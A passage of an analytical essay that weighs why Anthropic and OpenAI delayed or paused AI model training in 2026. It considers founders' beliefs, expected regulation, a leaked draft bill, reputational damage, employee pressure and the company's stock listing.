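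Company leaders who fear competition could sincerely want a rule that they won't follow alone. The position is also convenient, because asking for a law requires little of them until it passes. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, observed that eleven weeks after the first essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Others think Amodei asked for too little. He called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), while Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

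### Other reasons for caution

Leaders' beliefs explain much of Anthropic's conduct. Amodei has worked on AI's risks since 2016, before Anthropic existed. He and his co-founders would probably have refused autonomous weapons and delayed the next model under many other governance structures. Anthropic's structure may still have helped by preventing investors from replacing them. There is no public sign that investors tried, so the founders' voting power has apparently not been tested in this way.

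The same beliefs can favor speed. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun predicting that Anthropic will spend its new money on trying to reach self-improving AI before its rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. One would expect this mixed record from leaders who believe both that AI is dangerous and that they must stay near the front.

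Fear of regulation may also have encouraged restraint. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that they may push through an AI bill. A company that expects new rules has reason to look responsible and to help write them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't.

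In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin finds a more specific reason for suspicion in a leaked federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating privately. To stop a company from training a model, the Commerce Secretary would have had to prove to a single court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden many state laws. In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei wanted officials to be able to block dangerous training and states to remain free to go further in many areas. Wiblin is a critic describing a draft, but companies should be judged by the bills they lobby for as well as by their leaders' essays.

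Reputational damage better explains OpenAI's pauses, which came soon after embarrassing incidents, while states were suing or investigating the company. It explains Anthropic's November delay less well if Amodei is right that no incident prompted the delay, although Anthropic had admitted to several breaches earlier in the year.

Employees may be another cause. Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their leverage to defeat the board. If Axios is right, some of that leverage is now on the side of caution, even though nearly all of Anthropic's employees have become millionaires.

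The effect of Anthropic's listing is harder to identify. Pressure from new stockholders would explain why its products arrived on schedule and only future training was delayed. But a reputation for safety might also help sell shares. Anthropic's stock rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

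A longer delay would test them harder. In January, Anthropic's managers must decide whether their security and alignment work is good enough to start training. If it isn't, they will have to extend the delay while rivals release new models and stockholders watch the share price every day.
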